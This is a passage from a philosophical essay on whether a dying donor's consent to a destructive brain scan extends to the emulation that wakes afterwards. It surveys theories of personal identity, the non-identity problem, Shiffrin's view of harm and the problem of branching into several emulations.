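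Wiley and Koene also compare a person to a book or a song. Two printed copies contain the same novel, so perhaps a brain and its emulation can contain the same person. But damaging one copy doesn't damage the novel, while the emulation's distress is supposed to be Mara's own. *Personal Identity Theory*, a chapter on identity in bioethics, similarly objects that treating people as software would make them abstract things, like shapes, which exist concretely only in whatever has them.

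### The biological view

Eric Olson is the best-known defender of animalism, the view that each of us is a living human animal. An animal exists as long as it is alive, whatever happens to its mind. On this view, Mara existed before she had any thoughts, and she would still exist in a permanent coma. The emulation is not an animal, so it cannot be Mara, and the scan killed her.

According to the main argument for animalism, the animal in Mara's chair has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If Mara is something other than that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair, each believing itself to be Mara. Animalists avoid this by saying that Mara is the animal.

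Brain transplants pose a difficulty for animalism. In an example from *Personal Identity Theory*, surgeons move Alfred's cerebrum, the large outer part of the brain that holds his memories and values, into Bill's empty skull. Alfred's old body stays alive without a mind. Most people think that Alfred is now in Bill's body, but animalists must say that he is still in the old one. They can reply that our intuitions may mislead us here because they come from ordinary life, where a person's mental life and biological life never separate. The chapter still treats animalism as a serious contender.

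McMahan (1995), in *The Metaphysics of Brain Death*, thinks such transplants show that people are not organisms. If a man can wake up in a new body while his old body lies on the next table, he was never identical to the old body. McMahan holds that each of us is essentially a mind, and that a mind survives only as long as enough of the parts of the brain that produce consciousness, mainly in the cerebral hemispheres, still work or could be repaired. This is a biological view because it requires the same living brain tissue, though not the same body.

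McMahan's account is as unfavourable to premise 2 as Olson's. McMahan says that if doctors replaced a patient's destroyed hemispheres, the result would be a different mind, even if the new hemispheres were perfect duplicates. Mara's hemispheres have been sliced by Tuesday, so on his account her mind has ended and a different one has begun.

He supports the account with a hypothetical case of dementia. A man in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease learns that, after he has lost nearly all his memories and beliefs, his body will suffer terrible injuries without anaesthetic. It seems rational for him to be afraid for himself. If so, he will still exist when the pain comes. Almost nothing psychological will connect him to his present self by then, but his brain will have persisted and will still be able to feel.

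This is a strong argument that a person can survive without psychological continuity, but it does not show that she would fail to survive if her psychology continued without her brain, as it would in an emulation. To show that, McMahan relies on the claim that we cannot trace a mind independently of the brain that produces it. This is true of every mind we know of, but an emulation would be an exception, because engineers could trace its states back through the software and the scan.

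Parfit later thought that each of us is the part of a human being that does the thinking. Olson (2015) argues that this is inconsistent with any psychological-continuity account of identity, including Parfit's own. The two seem hard to combine in the case of a destructive scan. If Mara is a part of her brain, the technicians slice her up, however well they record the brain's pattern.

### The further-fact view

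Butler and the British philosopher Richard Swinburne hold that personal identity is a fact beyond all physical and psychological continuity. An example from Weir shows why this view is appealing. Surgeons are about to replace half your brain with silicon circuits. You know that someone will wake up with half your brain and many of your memories, but will it be you? It seems that there must be a yes or no answer, even if nobody can find out what it is.

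Parfit thought that people are like nations. Historians can know everything about the population, territory and government of England before and after 1066 and still wonder whether it was the same nation. They have nothing left to discover and can only decide how to use the words. If people are like this, then in unclear cases the question "Will it be me?" may have no answer apart from such a decision. Philosophers call this position reductionism because it reduces personal identity to physical and psychological continuity.

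Butler and Swinburne accept that their version of the further-fact view requires an indivisible soul. Other versions do not require souls and treat identity itself as a basic fact. Parfit rejected the view mainly because he did not believe that souls exist.

On the further-fact view, Mara may or may not wake up on Tuesday. Her soul might move to the computer when her brain stops working, but Weir says we have no reason to believe that it would. More computing power would not settle the question, because we lack evidence about where souls go. Weir concludes that people who hold this view should prefer changes that are as mild as possible, which rules out having their brains sliced up.

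### Williams's two stories

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, told two stories that make it hard to trust our intuitions about any of these views. In the first, an experimenter will move all of A's memories and character into B's body, and all of B's into A's. He will then give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks A beforehand to choose, on purely selfish grounds, which should get the money. A chooses the person with B's body. If the experimenter does as A asked, that person remembers making the choice and is glad of it. It seems obvious that A and B have swapped bodies.

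In the second story, someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. You are frightened. He adds that before the torture he will make you forget this conversation, which is no comfort. Then he says that he will wipe out all your memories, change your character, and give you memories of a life that nobody has lived. Next he says that he will instead copy the new memories from a real person's brain. Finally he says that he will put your memories into that other person. It doesn't seem reasonable to stop being afraid at any stage. Yet by the end he has described the same exchange of minds as in the first story, and now it seems that you will stay in your own body and be tortured.

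At the step where he copies another person's memories into your brain and leaves that person unharmed, hardly anyone would say that you have become that person. The last step changes only what happens to somebody else, so it is hard to see how it could move you out of your body. Chalmers's pessimistic argument depends on much the same thought.

Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, discusses Williams's claim that our judgment about the case depends on how we imagine it. Imagining it from the outside supports the psychological view, and from the inside, the bodily view. Mara's scan can be described both ways. From the outside, a woman goes into a clinic on Monday, and on Tuesday she is talking to her husband through a speaker. From the inside, technicians will cut your brain into slices, and afterwards a computer will run a program that remembers your life.

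Williams's second story is weaker evidence against a destructive scan than it first appears. You stay frightened in the story because the torturer will hurt the body you have now. A destructive scan leaves no such body to fear for, so we cannot use the story to work out where Mara will be instead. The story does support McMahan's claim that a mind can survive the loss of its contents. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* (2013) re-examines the story in an attempt to resist McMahan.

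Another response is that personal identity is largely a social construct, so whether a person survives the transfer depends partly on whether others accept the emulation as her. Bamford and Danaher (2017) argue for this view in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, using the example of Tibetan Buddhists who recognise a child as the reincarnated Dalai Lama. The view is plausible for marriage, property and friendship, but much less so for consent to suffering, because it would let Mara's relatives help to make her consent cover the emulation's pain by agreeing to call it Mara.

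### Weir's dilemma

Weir aims his argument at transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. He thinks they need one view of identity to explain why uploading is desirable and another to explain why it is possible. They want to upload so that they themselves can go on living. They think it is possible because they believe a person is nothing more than a pattern of memories and other mental states, which a computer could reproduce. But Parfit argued that if that is true, a person's own survival matters less than people usually think.

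One of Parfit's reasons comes from cases where only some of the continuities hold. If half of a woman's memories and traits survive an operation, it is partly up to us whether to call the result the same woman. Even David Lewis, who defended a psychological account of survival, accepted that any cut-off would be more or less arbitrary. Parfit thought that something as important as life and death could not depend on such a choice of words.

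Ernest Sosa replies that if we value personal identity and learn that it consists in psychological continuity, we should value psychological continuity. Similarly, someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces should come to love such solids, not stop loving cubes. Weir answers that someone who prizes amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness may reasonably lose interest in it when he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. Which example fits depends on whether we valued our survival because we thought it involved something deeper, such as a soul.

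Swinburne thought the continuities have no value in themselves. Parfit (1982) called this too strong, because without the links of memory and intention a person could not act, plan or even think. He still thought they matter less than people suppose identity does. Weir says he would rather live on through children and philosophy articles than through a digital replica.

A transhumanist could instead adopt the further-fact view, on which survival matters as much as it seems to, but then she has no good reason to think she would survive uploading. She could also give up on survival and value emulations for other reasons, though Weir thinks far fewer people would find this attractive.

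The dilemma is serious for a donor who is scanned in order to go on living. It weakens the consent argument less, because that argument requires the emulation to be Mara but does not require her survival to be worth having. If reductionism is true, a patient who wakes up after an operation is also only a continuation of the patient who signed the consent form, and his consent still counts. A critic who says the emulation's identity with Mara is too shallow for consent has to explain why the patient's identity with his earlier self is deep enough.

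### The views applied to premise 2

On the psychological view, premise 2 is true of Mara if the psychological links can have any reliable cause and the team took nearly all of the emulation's details from her brain. She is then the one who wakes up, and the next question is how far her waiver extends. If the links must have their normal cause, premise 2 is false, even though the emulation has all her memories.

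On both Olson's and McMahan's views, premise 2 is false and no technical progress could make it true. A team that accepted either view would have to treat Mara's signature as consent to her own death and find a separate justification for the risk to the person who wakes up.

Philosophers do not always accept the verdict that others expect from their view of personal identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that included a question about teletransportation but none about uploading. Overall, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. Among supporters of a psychological view, 67 per cent chose survival and 22 per cent death. Among supporters of a biological view, 70 per cent chose death and 12 per cent survival. Supporters of a further-fact view were more divided, with 47 per cent choosing death and 33 per cent survival.

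That division is understandable, because on the further-fact view the physical and psychological facts do not settle whether the emulation is the donor. Premise 2 could be true of Mara and false of the next donor on the same machine, and the records of the two scans might show no difference that explained why.

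## If the emulation is a new person: what could justify the risk

Suppose that premise 2 is false and the mind that wakes on Tuesday is somebody else. Mara's waiver then covers only what the team did to her, and the emulation has claims of its own. The team could have wronged it on Monday, before it existed, by scanning carelessly. In the same way, a man who buries broken glass in a wood wrongs a child who is born years later and cuts her foot on it.

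*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary emulation, Emma, whom a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of eager volunteers. All of them agreed to be scanned, but their consent plainly doesn't count as Emma's, since she is none of them. Mara's emulation is far more like Mara than Emma is like any volunteer, but if it is a new person, that likeness gives Mara no more authority over it than she would have over a twin.

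### Risks that people may impose on others

People put strangers at risk every day without their consent. A careful driver might kill a pedestrian, yet she doesn't need pedestrians' permission to drive. One explanation is that the total gains from driving exceed the losses, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the same reasoning would permit a lethal experiment on one person if enough others stood to gain.

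A better explanation is that pedestrians get something in return for the risk. They also ride in cars and rely on ambulances, and they expose other people to similar dangers. Mara's emulation is not part of such an exchange when it wakes, because the scanning team put it at risk and faced no comparable risk from it.

Sometimes a risk is acceptable because it is for the good of the person who bears it. Surgeons operate on an unconscious man after a car crash, although the operation might leave him in pain, because he will die without it. A team could best justify itself to the emulation with this kind of argument, but it would have to address the dangers of what other people might do to the emulation and what the scan might already have done to it.

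### Chomanski's genie

Chomanski deals with the danger from other people. He borrows Vrousalis's concept of vulnerability and makes it a matter of degree. A person is less vulnerable if several independent suppliers could help her, if she needs their help less badly, or if rules limit a supplier's freedom to refuse. An emulation is highly vulnerable on all three counts when a single company owns the computer it runs on.

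Adults make themselves vulnerable to friends and lovers, and their lives are better for it. Chomanski answers that they choose this vulnerability, as airline passengers do, and could usually survive without the friend or lover. He then uses two imaginary cases to test whether it is wrong to create someone who never chose to be so dependent.

In the first, a genie offers a man named Balthasar a frozen human embryo that would otherwise never develop. By magic, it will become a child with a high chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar, and nobody else, change the child's moods, intelligence and personality from a distance, or kill it. Everyone in Balthasar's world, including him, always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it. The child is as vulnerable as anyone could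 be, and never agreed to be, but nobody will exploit that.

The second case is the same except that the people are selfish and many enjoy hurting others. It would then be wrong to make the offer or accept it. Laws and inspectors would not help, because the inspectors would be as cruel as everyone else.

Because the child is equally vulnerable in both worlds, Chomanski concludes that whether one may impose that vulnerability depends largely on how other people will probably use their power. Real people fall between the two extremes, so he looks for institutions that would make even self-interested people treat emulations well. He therefore regards vulnerability as more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics.

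Chomanski doubts that the obvious institutions would work. Interest groups might capture a system of licences for making emulations. Several studies found that investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research subjects. Sandberg has proposed giving emulations legal ownership of their hardware, but Chomanski points out that the same imperfect people would have to enforce it.

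He prefers competition. Emulations that can earn money could pay rival agencies to protect them and switch if one failed them. They might also choose their citizenship, so countries would compete for their taxes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a more direct safeguard, a rule that sentient digital minds must be able to express a wish to leave their circumstances.

A market in protection would help severely distressed emulations least, though they need it most, because they cannot work or compare agencies. Chomanski faces a similar problem with emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of an abused animal emulation and keep part of the damages. The same rule could cover damaged human emulations. He admits that it would give the outsiders a financial interest in abuse, and suggests that companies insuring the makers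 of emulations might help limit this.

In a footnote, Chomanski says that matters would be easier if the emulation were the donor, because donors could arrange protection before the scan. But Mara could do that for a new person too, since only the holder of a claim can waive it but anyone can add protections for someone else. Parents buy insurance for a child and set up trusts for grandchildren who do not exist yet.

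The genie cases leave out the other danger, a bad scan. Chomanski stipulates that the child has a high chance of a decent life. Our willingness to let Balthasar accept suggests that some chance of a bad life is tolerable, but it doesn't show how large that chance can be or how bad the life.

### Expected benefit to the new person

The simplest defence of a risky scan is that the new person can expect to gain from it. Of the 100 emulations in Mara's example, 90 wake up healthy, eight are impaired, and two suffer a month of severe distress. Suppose that a month of this distress is as bad as 1,000 good months are good, and that the impaired emulations neither gain nor lose overall. The two months of distress then cancel out 2,000 good months, which the 90 healthy emulations together live through in a little over 22 months. On this reckoning, even a few years of healthy life would make the risk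 worthwhile.

The result is very different if the two emulations in distress suffer for as long as the healthy ones live. The expected benefit would then be positive only if a month of distress were less than 45 times as bad as a good month is good, and severe distress could easily be worse than that. A better scanner that left only one emulation in distress would roughly double the threshold of 45. Ending the distress after a month, in lives that last 50 years, would multiply it by 600. So a team that wanted to justify the risk by expected benefit should care at least as much about noticing and stopping distress as about preventing it.

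These sums add up the lives of different people, and the happiness of the 90 does not compensate the other two. An emulation that recovers after its month and lives for decades can weigh its own good years against the bad month, but one that the team deletes at the end of the month has had no good years. Good odds improve a patient's prospects because the patient exists before the operation. The deleted emulation did not exist before Tuesday, so the team did not improve its prospects by giving it the same 90 per cent chance of a healthy life.

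A 2 in 100 chance of severe distress is easiest to justify if the distress is short and the person who suffers it goes on to live a life they value. It is hard to justify if the team could have removed the errors with little effort, because the emulation could then have had that life without the risk.

Parents also create people who might suffer, and few of us think this is wrong. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's makers cannot use this comparison to justify creating her. They make her because she will be useful, they can foresee harms to her that are not mainly for her benefit, and a company does not flourish by raising offspring as a parent may. Mara's team could avoid some of these objections by making the emulation for its own sake, but Mara's own motive would still differ from a parent's. She is trying to go on living, so if the emulation is a new person, it exists because of a failed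 attempt to save her.

### Shiffrin's argument against unconsented benefits

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that even a large benefit does not generally justify harming someone who has not consented. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, a handout for a course in the philosophy of law, sets out her argument and several objections.

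Shiffrin was replying to Feinberg's analogy of a rescuer who breaks a man's arm while pulling him out of the water. Feinberg thought the man had not really been harmed, since being rescued was worth far more to him than an unbroken arm. If so, parents also have not harmed a child who has a painful inherited condition, could not have existed without it, and has a life worth living.

Shiffrin answered that the rescuer, unlike the parents, saved someone from a greater harm. You may burn an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to stop his face from burning. It is much less clear that you may burn his arm to make his face extremely attractive, even if he would gain more from his looks than he lost from the burn. She calls the attractive face a pure benefit, meaning one that does not consist in preventing a harm.

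Shiffrin's main example is a man called Wealthy, who can give away some of his money only by dropping gold bricks from a balloon. One brick breaks the arm of another man, Unlucky, who gets to keep it. Unlucky may be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks he can still demand compensation for his arm, even if the chance of hitting anyone was very low.

Shiffrin argued that procreation resembles the gold bricks case. Nobody is harmed by never being conceived, so parents do not rescue a child from anything by having it. They give it a pure benefit and impose burdens along with it. She accepted that this applies to all parents. She concluded that parents owe their children something for the burdens of life, which would explain why the law can make them pay child support, but she did not conclude that people should stop having children.

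Her distinction gives another reason why it matters whether the emulation is Mara. If Mara is dying and the emulation is Mara, the team is like the rescuer, since it has saved her from death at the risk of a month of distress. If the emulation is a new person, the team is like Wealthy. It has given somebody a large gift they didn't ask for, their life, and in two cases out of 100 the gift immediately does them serious harm.

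One reply from critics is that Wealthy's behaviour seems wrong partly because a falling brick could kill someone, and that the case would be less clear if he risked only a broken arm. This reply does not help the scanning team much, because severe distress in the emulation may be worse than a broken arm.

Another reply is that harms and benefits can lie on a single scale as long as a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. We would then be reluctant to accept a harm for the sake of a benefit, but a large enough benefit could still justify it, and decades of healthy life might be large enough. Shiffrin would object that a single scale classifies cases oddly. On such a scale, a man whose wellbeing falls from 422 to 421 is harmed and one whose wellbeing rises from minus five to zero benefits, although the first remains far better off. She thinks that harms are conditions that are bad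 in themselves, such as pain, whatever a person's condition was before. But it isn't obviously wrong to classify the first man's loss as a harm, since we commonly speak of losses in this way.

The bluntest reply is that one of Shiffrin's premises must be false if together they imply that nearly all parents have wronged their children. This is reasonable for parents, because most people are more confident that ordinary parents do no wrong by having children than they are in any theory of harm. The reply has less force against her verdict on emulations, because nobody has made one yet and we have no settled belief that making one is morally acceptable.

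On Shiffrin's view, the scan might still be permissible, but the team would be answerable to the emulation for what went wrong, including the cost of repairing and looking after it.

### The non-identity problem

The team might reply to the distressed emulation, "If we had not taken the risk, you would not exist." Philosophers have discussed replies of this kind since the 1980s under the name "the non-identity problem."

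*The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* describes Wilma, who can take a pill before conceiving. The pill is easy to take and has no side effects, but she finds it inconvenient and conceives at once. Her daughter, Pebbles, has a significant and irreversible disability. Had Wilma taken the pill and waited, she would have had a different, healthier child, Rocks. It seems wrong of her not to wait, yet waiting would not have given Pebbles a better life, because Pebbles would not have existed.

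The difficulty comes from the idea, in Parfit's words, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". If Pebbles's life is worth living and nobody else is worse off, Wilma's choice is bad for nobody, so she seems to have done nothing wrong. An emulation that sued its makers could run into the same reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most courts have rejected such claims by impaired children, because negligence law requires that the negligence made the child worse off.

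Whether the scanning team can use this excuse depends on whether a better scan would have produced a different person. Parfit compares two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that would otherwise disable their children, which helps children who already exist in the womb. The other would find women with a condition that disappears within two months and advise them to postpone pregnancy, which leads to different children.

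Correcting an error before switching on the emulation looks like treatment during pregnancy. Suppose that the slices of Mara's brain are intact, but the software has traced some of the nerve fibres wrongly, and another week of checking would find the mistakes. Presumably the same emulation would then wake up healthy. If the team skipped that week, the emulation could complain that they rushed, and they could not reply that it exists only because they did.

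The case is less clear if Mara waits ten years for a better scanner. The later emulation would come from the same donor but start with ten more years of memories. One could say that it would be the same individual with different memories, as Mara would still be Mara if she had had a different childhood, or that an emulation is tied to the particular scan it came from, so the delay would produce somebody else. Sharing a donor isn't enough to make two emulations the same individual, because two emulations of Mara running in separate rooms would have separate pains. Philosophers have no agreed starting point for an emulation comparable to the meeting of a particular egg and sperm.

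Even if the donor is dying and cannot wait, the team could preserve her brain as Cerullo describes and scan it decades later. The brain would gain no new memories in the meantime, so this delay is closer to correcting the tracing than to postponing a pregnancy. The team's excuse is strongest when the slicing has destroyed information that nobody can recover. An unflawed emulation of that brain is then impossible, and the team can only choose whether to run the flawed one.

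Several philosophers would reject the excuse even there. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave for $50,000. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the couple would have had a different child or none. If non-identity excuses the scanning team, it seems to also excuse this couple and a company that made emulations to enslave them.

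David Boonin accepts that choices like these are not wrong, provided the life is worth living. He thinks our intuitions mislead us because a low quality of life usually means that somebody has made a person worse off. His view would still not justify creating an emulation whose distress never ended and outweighed everything else in its life. David Heyd goes further. He denies that we can compare existing with never existing, so he thinks creating even a miserable person does not wrong them, which would be very hard to justify to an emulation in agony.

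Others drop the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone, and judge a choice by how much wellbeing it leads to, whoever enjoys it. On this view, Wilma was wrong not to wait, and a team should wait for the better scanner even if a different emulation results. But if only the total counts, a huge number of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. It is especially awkward for emulations, because software is easy to copy.

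A rights-based answer avoids these sums. *Wrongful Life* defends the principle that someone who knowingly creates a person who will be unable to enjoy a right violates that right. If an emulation has a right to relief from severe distress, a team must not run a scan that it knows will produce distress nobody can relieve. The principle is less decisive when the team knows that two scans in 100 will go wrong but not which two.

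Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, conclude that a child can rarely meet Feinberg's strict conditions for being harmed by its own creation. They focus instead on parents' responsibilities. Applied to emulations, this would shift the focus from whether the scan harmed the emulation to whether its makers were ready to care for it. Mara cannot care for it after a destructive scan, so somebody else would have to accept that responsibility before Monday.

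### Consent by a guardian or a committee

Rothblatt's IEET essay offers another substitute for the new mind's own consent, for readers who doubt that a mindclone and its original are the same person. Parents can consent to experimental treatment for a newborn, as long as they put the baby's interests ahead of the experiment. Rothblatt argues that a review board, a psychiatrist or a lawyer could likewise consent for a mind that does not exist yet. It makes no sense to ask a person whether she wants to be born, so someone else has to decide.

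She also describes how such a board might limit the risk. Developers would first build software that can reason but feels nothing. They would then add feelings that no self experiences, followed by the memories and habits of the person they were copying. They would connect the parts last, which is when she thinks a subject who can suffer first exists. A board would approve a small, brief connection, look at the results, and then allow a longer one, much as regulators let drug companies begin with tiny doses. If the instruments showed a serious problem, the developers would put the mind to sleep.

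Rothblatt concedes that "some tortured minds may be created inadvertently" and compares them to patients injured by an approved drug. She also expects the first mindclones to get little formal protection, because regulators will not believe there is anyone to protect. The earliest and most dangerous attempts might therefore have no review board.

Her stages suit a mind that engineers assemble from modules. A scanned brain is copied whole, so nobody could switch on Mara's reasoning without her capacity to feel. The team could still run the whole emulation for a second, check it, and only then run it for a minute. But tuning it by trial and error might mean starting and deleting many damaged versions. Bradley and Saad count destroying such versions among the wrongs Emma's makers commit, at least where the versions are persons.

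A guardian needs somebody to act for. Parents can accept a risky treatment for a sick newborn because the baby is already ill and the treatment may save its life. Before it is first run, an emulation has no illness and no life to save, so a board cannot choose what is best for it in the way that parents choose for a sick child. The board can judge whether the risk is reasonable, and its refusal could prevent a great deal of suffering. But its approval is closer to a safety inspection than to a patient's consent, so an emulation that is harmed can still have a complaint against the people who made it.

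Mara would make a poor guardian for the emulation. She badly wants the scan to go ahead, and after a destructive scan she will not be there to change her mind if something goes wrong. A board could at least order a pause.

### What the emulation would have agreed to

When doctors treat an unconscious man, they often rely on what he would say if he could speak, and his family can help them guess. Mara can guess what her emulation would say much better than any family could, since it will wake up with her values, her tolerance for risk and her memory of weighing the odds. Parents, by contrast, know almost nothing about what their future child will want. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, one respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about this kind of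 survival would by definition be enthusiastic too.

This also weakens one of Shiffrin's replies to her critics. They suggested that a rescuer may break a drowning man's arm because the man would agree to it, whereas Wealthy cannot assume that strangers would accept a broken arm for a gold brick. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's handout, Shiffrin first replies that harm counts for more than benefit even when consent is equally likely in both cases. Her second reply is that if the problem is that people value benefits differently, so that we cannot guess who would agree, then parents have the same problem with their children. A donor who knows the emulation's tastes from the inside has much less of this problem.

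But on Monday, Mara wanted to go on living herself. If she is dying, she may accept a 2 in 100 chance of severe distress because the alternative is death. If the emulation is a new person, its alternative was never existing, which it had no reason to fear. So we can't infer from Mara's willingness to take a risk to save her own life whether she would accept the same risk so that someone could create a copy of her.

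Sharing Mara's values may even make things worse for the emulation. It wants Mara to survive, to grow old with her husband and to see her children marry. If it comes to believe that Mara is dead and that it is a different person, it may feel that the plan it remembers making has failed.

Before the scan, the team could ask Mara a better question. She would imagine waking up to learn that she is not Mara, that Mara died the day before, and that someone took these odds to create her. Would she be glad that they had? Some donors who eagerly signed the form might say no. A thoughtful yes would be evidence that the emulation will not resent its creation, and the team should take it into account.

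Mara's prediction would still be evidence about a choice that nobody made. A neighbour who would gladly have lent you his car can still complain if you took it without asking. The difference between predicted and actual consent is greater when the harm is severe. The emulation's reaction after it wakes raises separate questions. The prediction is also least reliable for the two emulations in distress, because the errors that caused the distress may have changed the values on which Mara based her answer.

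## Branching: when the donor survives or there are several emulations

So far Mara has had at most one successor. But a company could run two emulations from one scan, since software is easy to copy, and a non-destructive scan would leave Mara alive alongside her emulation. Philosophers use the term branching for cases where one person is psychologically continuous with two or more beings who exist at the same time. Branching is a serious problem for the psychological view, on which an accurate emulation seemed to be Mara as long as there was no other candidate, but not for the biological view, on which no emulation is ever the donor.

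### The proof that one donor cannot be two emulations

Suppose that a destructive scan of a donor, D, produces two emulations, A and B, on separate machines. They are equally accurate, so if D is A, D should also be B. If D is both, then A is D because identity is symmetric, and A is B because identity is transitive.

But A is not B. Perry (1972) imagines two people who wake up in hospital with the mind of one patient, Jones. One is lying down and thinking of Jones's wife, while the other is sitting up and thinking of his nurse, so whoever they are, "they are not each other". Similarly, A might be in distress while B listens to music. *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, a post on the University of Oxford's Uehiro blog, argues that if the products of a split were one person, one could not die while the other lived on.

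So D cannot be both A and B. D could be A alone, but nothing favours A over B. The same proof works if B is the donor's surviving body instead of a second emulation.

Treating A and B as one person with a mind in two places, which is close to what Rothblatt says about mindclones, fits badly with consent. If A begs for a pause and B, who is comfortable, tells the team to carry on, one competent adult has refused and agreed at the same moment. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit recalls considering and rejecting the single-person view, along with the suggestion that the two resulting people together make up the original person, as three crowns make up the Pope's crown.

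Branching could also happen during the procedure. The Uehiro post discusses a proposal by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe, in which surgeons cut the connections between the halves of a patient's brain and use electrodes to join each half to an artificial hemisphere. If consciousness spread across both joins, there would be two minds, each part biological and part artificial. Surgeons would then detach the artificial hemispheres and connect them to each other, leaving three minds, or two if they also reconnected the biological halves. Unlike slicing, this procedure might never interrupt the patient's consciousness.

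The post compares the result to an early embryo that splits into identical twins. Neither twin is the embryo, and the post's answer to whether the embryo survives is "Maybe. Yes, and also no." That answer may be enough for an embryo, which doesn't consent to anything, but when a patient has accepted a risk, it matters more which of the later minds accepted it.

### Rules against branching, and the closest continuer

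The usual repair to the psychological view is a non-branching clause, which says that a later being is Mara only if it is psychologically continuous with her and no other being is. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, explains why reductionists need such a clause. The continuities they rely on can typically hold between one earlier being and several later ones, so without the clause they would have to accept either that identity is not transitive or that several people can share one body.

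*Delayed Fission and Personal Identity* (2013) describes the standard view of cases where one person has two simultaneous successors. The original ceases to exist and two new people replace her, so there are three people in all. On this view, neither of Mara's emulations would have signed her waiver, and it would not cover them.

Gustafsson thinks it is far from obvious what form the non-branching clause should take. Suppose the team starts A, an emulation of Mara, on Tuesday and starts B from the same file a year later. A may have been Mara until the team started B elsewhere, or A may never have been Mara because the team would later start B. The clause could ignore emulations started late enough, but then it needs a cutoff. A surviving donor is even more awkward. Read literally, the clause implies that the woman who walks out of the clinic is not Mara, since the emulation is also continuous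 with the Mara who walked in.

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory avoids this result because a surviving donor is a closer continuer of her earlier self than her emulation is. Nozick held that if two emulations are equally close, neither is the original.

The ranking will not always be so easy. Suppose the donor survives the scan but loses most of her memories, while the emulation keeps them all. The survivor is physically closer to the donor as she was before the scan, but the emulation is psychologically closer. Whether a distressed emulation counts as having agreed to the risk would then depend on how much weight the theory gives to each kind of closeness.

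### Parfit's answer

Parfit thought that the puzzle arises because we care too much about identity. If A alone would have been as good for Mara as ordinary survival, it is hard to see how adding B, who takes nothing away from A, could make the outcome as bad as death. *Replication Ethics* (Kent 2019) quotes Parfit's short version, "Two does not equal zero." On this account, neither emulation is Mara, but her relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, so she has the same reason to dread A's distress as to dread her own.

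That does not show that she can consent to it, because only the holder of a claim can waive it, and if A is not Mara, A's claims are not hers. A follower of Parfit could reply that this rule is too crude. If a patient's consent remains valid from one day to the next only because memory, intention and character connect her to her earlier self, then Mara's consent should also be valid for A, who is connected to Mara in the same way.

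The argument is weakest where it moves from concern for a person to authority to consent for them. A father may dread his grown son's operation more than he would dread his own, but the surgeon will still ask the son for consent. A follower of Parfit can answer that the father does not share his son's memories and intentions, and that psychological continuity provides both concern and authority. This may be right, but the case of division supports only the claim about concern. The claim about authority belongs to premise 3 of the consent argument and needs a separate defence.

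### Lewis and the two people who signed

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, defends a view that implies the emulation itself gave consent. He held that a person is a series of brief, psychologically linked person-stages, and that two people can share some of their stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. If Mara has a non-destructive scan and one emulation wakes, there were two people all along. One goes home and the other wakes in the computer, but they shared every stage until the scan, so both consented to it.

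The person who becomes the emulation was therefore in the clinic on Monday, in a human body, and signed the form after hearing the odds. If the emulation wakes in distress, it cannot object that nobody asked for its consent.

The difficulty is working out what the signature meant. Lewis argued that any thought in a shared stage belongs to both people, so neither can then have a wish for themselves alone. Their wish to survive must be plural, either a weak wish that at least one of them survives or a strong wish that both do. Consent would have to be plural too, so "I accept the risk" would mean something like "each of us accepts whatever happens to them individually".

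A donor who understood this could mean exactly that, but most donors facing a non-destructive scan would probably think, "I will go home, and the copy will run the risk." According to Lewis, when someone does not know they will divide, the word "me" in their thoughts refers to neither person, because it presupposes that there is only one. He still credited them with an unspoken weak wish to survive, because the one who lives on plainly gets what it wanted. There is no similar reason to think that a donor who expects to go home is tacitly willing to suffer in a computer.

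Parfit objected to Lewis's treatment of the wish to survive. If one of the two people dies soon after the split and the other lives for years, Lewis counts the wish of the one who dies early as satisfied. "But isn't this the wrong person?" Parfit asked. Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, gives a more vivid version of the objection. Ted divides into Fred and Ed, and afterwards someone tortures Fred while Ed lies in the sun in Hawaii. If sharing a stage were enough to make Fred's future matter to Ed in the way his own does, Ed ought to fear something that will never happen to him.

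Lewis would probably reply that, before the split, Ed could not have feared for himself as opposed to Fred. Sider answers with the example of a man in a coma who will recover in a year and then face torture. The future torture is bad for the man now, though he cannot think about it, so what matters to a person does not depend on what he can want.

This weakens the consent that Lewis's view provides. On Monday, the person who would become the emulation already had interests of its own, but it could not think about them apart from the survivor's or refuse separately. It had to share a single decision with someone who was going to be much better off.

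Sider also finds it preposterous that two people were in the room before the branching. He asks why, if each weighed 150 pounds, they did not weigh 300 pounds together. Lewis answered that we sometimes count overlapping things as one. Where two roads run together, for example, we tell someone crossing there that she has one road to cross. Sider thinks that in such cases we are counting stretches of road, not roads. Parfit compared Lewis's view to the claim that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

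Oddly, the number of people who signed the consent form depends on how many emulations the company later runs. If it runs 1,000, then 1,000 people signed.

### Sider's stages and branching identity

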